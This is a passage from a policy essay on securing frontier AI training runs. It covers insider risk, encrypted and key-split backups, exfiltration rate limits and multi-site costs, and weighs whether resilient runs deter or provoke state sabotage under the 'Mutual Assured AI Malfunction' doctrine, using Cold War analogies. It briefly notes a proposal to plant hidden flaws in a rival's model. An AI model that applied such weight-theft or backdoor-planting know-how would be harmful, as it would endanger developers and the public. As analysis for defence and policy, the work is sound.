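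More sites also mean more employees with access. Suppose that each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bribed, threatened or recruited during a run. With 200 such employees, the chance that at least one is compromised is 18 per cent, and with 20 it is 2 per cent. If every sensitive action requires two people, an insider needs an accomplice, and the chance that at least two of the 200 are compromised is about 1.7 per cent. However, an insider may be able to deceive a colleague instead of recruiting one.

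Requiring a second person's approval can also slow recovery. If each of Meta's 466 interruptions in 54 days had involved an extra five-minute wait for approval, the run would have lost 39 more hours, or 3 per cent of its time. It makes more sense to let the run restart automatically from a known checkpoint, and to require approval for changing the code or data or copying the weights elsewhere.

### Encrypted backups

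If the backups are encrypted, a thief also needs the key to use them. Suppose there are one working copy and nine backups, each with a 2 per cent risk of theft. Encrypting the backups with a single key that carries the same risk cuts the chance that a thief gets a usable model from 18 per cent to 2.3 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the working copy. Encryption also cuts the expected loss added by the off-site backup from $120 million to $2.4 million, far less than the $45 million the backup is worth.

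Encryption can't retrieve a stolen copy. The thief can keep the file and wait for the key to leak, and changing the key protects only later copies. The machines that train the model also need readable weights, unless their chips can keep data encrypted in memory, as RAND recommends. An employee authorized to use the key can still misuse it.

Losing the key is as bad as losing every backup, so encryption creates a new common-mode failure. A second copy of the key guards against loss but gives a thief two chances to steal it. Adi Shamir published a better solution in 1979, which divides the key into shares. For example, any three of five shares can rebuild the key, while any two reveal nothing about it. The next table assumes that each share or complete key has an independent 2 per cent chance of theft and 5 per cent chance of loss.

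| Arrangement | Thief gets the key | Owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 5% |
| Two complete keys | 4% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three shares | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.008% | 0.12% |

Splitting the key makes both accidents rarer than they are with a single key, which adding complete copies can't do. The drawback is mainly delay, since three people or three sites have to cooperate before the owner can read a backup. A six-hour delay hardly matters if it happens only after the loss of a site. Restarts after chip failures, where such a delay would be intolerable, use copies in memory instead. The owner also has to keep the shares separate, because five shares that depend on one company-wide login amount to a single key.

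Another option is to slow theft of the model by limiting how fast data can leave. A thief could use a link that backs up Llama's training state to another region within minutes to steal it just as quickly. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic said it had begun to limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At an assumed limit of 100 megabits a second, Llama's training state would take four and a half days to transfer, which would give staff time to notice.

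The same limit would slow the owner's backups. The newest complete off-site copy would be four and a half to nine days old, instead of an hour or two. With a 2 per cent chance of losing the site, the expected delay would cost about $7 million per run. That is cheap if the limit prevents even a small fraction of a $6 billion theft. Exempting a backup line from the limit would restore the backups' speed, but that line would need guarding as closely as the weights.

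### Can every site be equally secure?

Encryption helps protect stored copies, but it helps much less with a run that several sites train together. In decoupled training, each site works on a complete copy of the model. If eight sites each have a 2 per cent risk of theft, the risk that at least one copy is stolen is about 15 per cent. To bring that back to 2 per cent, the owner has to reduce the risk at each site to about 0.25 per cent.

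Keeping the overall risk of theft across eight sites as low as at one takes about eight times the spending at each site, or about 65 times as much in total, under the simplest contest formula, A / (A + x), if the thief makes an equally strong attempt everywhere. If the thief has the resources for only one attempt, equal protection at eight sites costs eight times as much as at one. Nobody knows whether spending on security follows this formula at such low risks, but protecting more sites clearly costs more.

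The cost of physical security rises less steeply with the number of sites. Dividing a square campus of 26 square kilometres into eight equal, separate squares lengthens the total fence from about 20 kilometres to 58. Even if each site needs $20 million of fences and barriers, the total is $160 million, or about half a per cent of a $30 billion project. Air defence is harder to share, since sites far apart may each need their own interceptors. The UAE's plan to disperse its campus could raise the cost of defending it from the air. Eight experienced, trustworthy security teams are probably harder to get than fences, because an owner can't order them from a supplier.

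An owner could instead give each site only some of the model's layers, so that a thief at one site gets only a fragment, but the run would then need every site to continue. In reinforcement learning, the scattered machines that generate attempts need less fortification against disruption, since the run continues without them. But they still hold recent weights, so the owner can't reduce their protection against theft.

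For sites abroad, the owner also has to consider whose laws and officials can reach the machines. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. The owner could reasonably use the more exposed sites for older models and work that needs no secret weights, and keep the model in training and the shares of its backup key in the few places it can defend properly.

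## Would training runs that survive attack deter sabotage or provoke it?

A government that fears a rival's model has reasons to want it poorly defended. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, could dominate all the others. A state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close to building one. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

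MAIM depends on projects staying easy to disrupt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. It recommends that states agree on inspections, discuss red lines, and avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks's commentary on the original MAIM paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, puts security against terrorists and insiders ahead of security against superpowers. He considers RAND's third or fourth security level much more important than the fifth.

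*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the threat of sabotage as one of several possible regimes, and suggests that this regime may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. Good recovery could make sabotage much harder.

### Can the attacker count on success?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. A nuclear power can be almost certain that its retaliation would devastate an attacker, but a saboteur can't be that sure of stopping a project, because the owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. A government that isn't confident of success and would risk a war may decide not to try, and its rival may suspect that the threat is a bluff.

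Strategists call this deterrence by denial, or persuading an opponent that an action will fail. Deterrence by punishment means persuading them that they would regret the action even if it succeeded. Both sides rely on denial. The saboteur threatens to keep the project from finishing, and a resilient owner tries to show that sabotage won't stop it.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis thinks the owner of a training run has the advantage over a saboteur. Developers can go back to the last good state, so sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Delay is a weak threat to a government that hopes to gain lasting dominance, so the saboteur would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to start a war.

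In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A saboteur wouldn't need to hit hundreds if the dangerous run occupied only a few sites, but the other sites matter if the run can move to them.

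Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. An owner who hardens against sabotage has less left for research, even if no attack comes. Refusing inspections and hardening anyway would also reveal the owner's intentions to rivals. Their point about cost is convincing for bunkers but much weaker for off-site checkpoints, or for a second cluster that earns money from customers until the run needs it.

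No formal model of AI rivalry seems to include both sabotage and resilience. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the usual case for racing, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They intend only the order of these numbers to matter. Neither state can sabotage the other in this model.

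As an illustration, treat the numbers as real amounts and suppose that sabotage stops a lone racer with probability s, leaving it with b. Racing beats holding back if

4(1 − s) + bs > 3

If losing the project to sabotage is no worse than giving it up, the racer's payoff after sabotage, b, is 3, and the temptation to race disappears only if sabotage is certain. If the wasted investment lowers b to 1, a one-in-three chance of sabotage is enough to remove the temptation. If resilience then cuts the chance of sabotage from 0.5 to 0.2, the average payoff from racing rises from 2.5 to 3.4. Racing is again better than giving up, unless the expense of resilience lowers the payoff by more than 0.4. MAIM might therefore survive expensive bunkers but not cheap recovery.

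### What a rival can see

An underground data centre takes years to dig, and rivals can watch the work by satellite. They would know long in advance that the site will become harder to attack, which may give them a reason to strike early. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before Iraq had loaded the fuel, partly because a later attack could have spread radioactive material.

An invented example shows how a deadline changes a rival's decision. The rival thinks there is an even chance that a project will become dangerous. Stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 to the rival, stopping a harmless one is worth nothing, and expected retaliation subtracts 20 from the gain of any attack. An attack works 80 per cent of the time against an ordinary site or an unfinished bunker, and 30 per cent of the time against a finished bunker or a run that can already continue elsewhere. A rival that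 waits will attack only if it learns that the project is dangerous. The table gives the rival's average gain.

| Project | Strike now | Wait, certain to learn in time | Wait, even chance of learning in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary site | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Bunker under construction | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Run already dispersed | −5 | 5 | 2.5 |

A rival that trusts its intelligence reports leaves the ordinary site alone for now. It attacks the unfinished bunker at once, because it would lose most of its chance of success by waiting. It has no similar reason to rush an attack on the dispersed run, but only because the owner finished dispersing it before the rival could respond. If the rival had seen the dispersal coming, it would have faced the same choice as with the bunker.

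Spare compute and extra training sites are easier to prepare without causing alarm. Companies already spread training across sites to get enough electricity, and they buy chips to serve customers, so a rival that sees a second campus learns little about whether its owner is preparing for sabotage.

A state considering sabotage also learns little about the project itself. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states can't track each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are visible but may be poor guides to progress. A state might attack by mistake after seeing its rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service. It might also miss a better algorithm, as American policymakers seem to have done before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025. Decentralized development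 makes monitoring harder because intelligence services have more places to watch.

The last column of the table shows that when the rival has only an even chance of learning in time, it does better to attack the ordinary site immediately. It still leaves the dispersed run alone, because an attack would probably fail. But secrecy can cancel the protection that dispersal gives if it makes the rival more suspicious. Once the rival thinks the project is more than 80 per cent likely to become dangerous, it does better to strike the dispersed run as well.

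Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how a state would know when to carry out its threat. They also argue that vague red lines can still deter, as they do for cyberattacks on the American power grid. A vague line may well restrain a data centre's owner, but it does less to help a rival decide whether the data centre has crossed it.

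They may also overestimate how much hardening reveals about a project's aims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenth of large projects are bids for dominance, and that half of those and one in 20 of the others go underground. An underground project then has a 53 per cent chance of being a bid for dominance. If fear of drones raises the share of other projects that go underground to a third, that chance falls to 14 per cent. Since the attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026, many more owners have had an innocent reason to build underground.

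### Does cyber defence invite missiles?

Some supporters of MAIM have a reason to oppose very good cyber defence. If a state can quietly disrupt a training run over a network, it doesn't need to bomb the building. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* therefore suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue the fifth security level. Weaker security would also let rivals see more of what the project is doing. Delaney doesn't endorse this himself, and for people who prefer the race he suggests hardened data centres and distributed training.

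The argument depends on a state being willing to bomb a project that it can't hack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival values stopping the project at 100. Hacking works 60 per cent of the time and has drawbacks that the rival rates at 10, while a missile strike works 80 per cent of the time and has drawbacks that it rates at 60, mostly the risk of war. The rival's average net gain is 50 from hacking and 20 from a missile strike, so it hacks. If better defences cut the success rate of hacking to 5 per cent, the rival turns to missiles.

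By contrast, a rival that values stopping the project at 70 would gain 32 from hacking but lose 4 by firing missiles, so the same cyber defences deter it completely. In this example, those defences would make a rival switch to missiles only if it valued stopping the project at more than 75. If the run could also survive the loss of a building, so that a missile strike worked only 40 per cent of the time, that threshold would rise to 150. An owner who worries about provoking a missile strike therefore has a reason to prepare for the loss of a site while improving its cyber defences.

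A state also has options between hacking and missiles. Delaney mentions hiring criminals to damage cables or grid connections, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of AI chips for months or years. Hacking is also not necessarily a safe alternative to bombing. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

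The physical attacks on data centres in 2026 don't settle whether training runs that survive attack deter sabotage or provoke it. Iran and Ukraine struck during wars already under way, and there is no sign that either did so because hacking had failed. The attacks do weaken Wildeford and Delaney's argument that governments regard missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, at least in wartime.

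Leaving a network open to one superpower is risky because other intruders may find the same weakness. Hendrycks prefers the third or fourth level to keep out criminals and terrorists while leaving superpowers able to get in. But a superpower that can get in to disrupt a run may also be able to steal the weights, and recovery can't undo the theft.

### How much delay does a rival need?

For a commercial owner, a month's delay costs roughly a month's revenue. In a race, the harm from a delay depends on the size of the lead. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance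 that events would unfold as MAIM describes.

Suppose a project leads its rival by six months and good recovery limits the delay from any attack to one month. One successful attack cuts the lead to five months, and six eliminate it. If an attack succeeds every three months, the leader works for only two months in three. With a year of work left, it needs 18 months to finish, the same as an undisturbed rival. With only six months of work left, it finishes in about nine months, three months before the rival.

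If faster recovery cuts the delay from each attack to a week, taken here as a quarter of a month, the same campaign delays the year of work by about one month. The attacker would then need 24 successful attacks, or roughly one every three weeks, to erase the lead. If each attack carried an independent 5 per cent risk of war, the combined risk would be 26 per cent for six attacks and 71 per cent for 24. Faster recovery can therefore deter a campaign of sabotage even when it hardly affects the decision to attempt a single attack.

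These figures assume that the rival can train without being sabotaged. In tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other, and both slowed down without stopping. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and players in a game can't show how well real attacks would work. If both sides lost a third of their working time, mutual sabotage would lengthen the lead, because a rival six months of work behind would need nine months to do that work.

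Covert attacks are also hard to repeat, because a defender who discovers one usually closes the route it used. If the first attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that chance falls by a fifth after every attempt, even an endless campaign succeeds only 2.5 times on average. If the chance falls by only a twentieth each time, about 18 attempts produce six successes on average. Even a successful attack may do only part of the intended damage. MIRI's essay cites Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

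Open warfare makes repeated attacks easier, as Iran showed by striking the same Gulf sites again over several months. But those sites couldn't move, and most of their customers had already gone elsewhere. An attacker trying to stop a training run that moved would have to find it again after each move.

Sabotage that makes a model hard to trust may need little repetition. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust it for military work. The owner could restore the run within an hour but still spend months checking whether the claim was true.

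Delay also matters more if progress speeds up. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people, and they report that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. If capability doubled every month, a six-month lead would mean a 64-fold advantage. A month's delay would cut that to 32-fold, which would do little to reassure a rival government. It might conclude that limited sabotage was pointless and consider something much more destructive.

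### Silos, submarines and shelters

The superpowers faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles. The first American intercontinental missiles stood above ground and took time to fuel, so a surprise attack could have destroyed them before launch. Each side therefore had a reason to fire first in a crisis. In the 1960s the United States put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in concrete silos, miles apart so that one warhead couldn't destroy two. It also put other missiles on submarines.

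These investments protected second-strike capability, a state's ability to respond to a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast calls this capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence.

The silos lost much of their value as missiles became more accurate. Against a hardened target, halving a warhead's typical miss distance does as much as making it eight times as powerful, so better guidance could offset much of the protection from hardening. In the 1970s both sides also put several warheads on each missile, which let one missile threaten several silos.

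In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have had 23 shelters, and the Soviet Union would have had to hit all of them to be sure of destroying it. The plan met strong local opposition and would have cost tens of billions of dollars, and President Reagan cancelled it in 1981. The United States eventually put 50 of the missiles, each with up to ten warheads, in old Minuteman silos, where they made unusually valuable targets. A developer that put all its best chips in one bunker would create a similarly valuable target.

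Mobility kept its value better, because even an accurate warhead can't hit a submarine that nobody can find. An owner with suitable sites can move a training run by transferring its checkpoint to another data centre, far more cheaply than a government can hide a missile.

Mazarr draws on this history to propose Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM. Under this plan, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would disperse, conceal, harden and duplicate its own infrastructure. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, which stayed peaceful because neither side could gain from striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War and recommend making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict.

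The comparison has a serious weakness. A missile in a silo can deter an attack without ever being fired, and protecting it need not threaten a rival that doesn't plan to attack. Protecting a training run lets it continue until it produces the AI system the rival fears. In that respect it is closer to a national missile defence, which the superpowers restricted by treaty in 1972 because a state with a good enough defence might feel safe to strike first.

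How much this weakness matters depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single run would be worth a war. In that case, resilience removes a reason to attack without giving rivals much more to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja think one project could leap ahead within months. If they are right, a run that nobody can stop is what would frighten rivals most.

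Missile basing also suggests a way to reduce the conflict between resilience and openness. Missiles on trucks were hard to target but also hard to count, so the 1991 START treaty restricted where the launchers could operate and required each side to display some of them to the other's satellites on request. A state could let inspectors check how much computing a project uses, and for what, while keeping its backups and spare sites. Rivals would then have less reason to attack out of ignorance, although inspectors would learn where some of the sites were.
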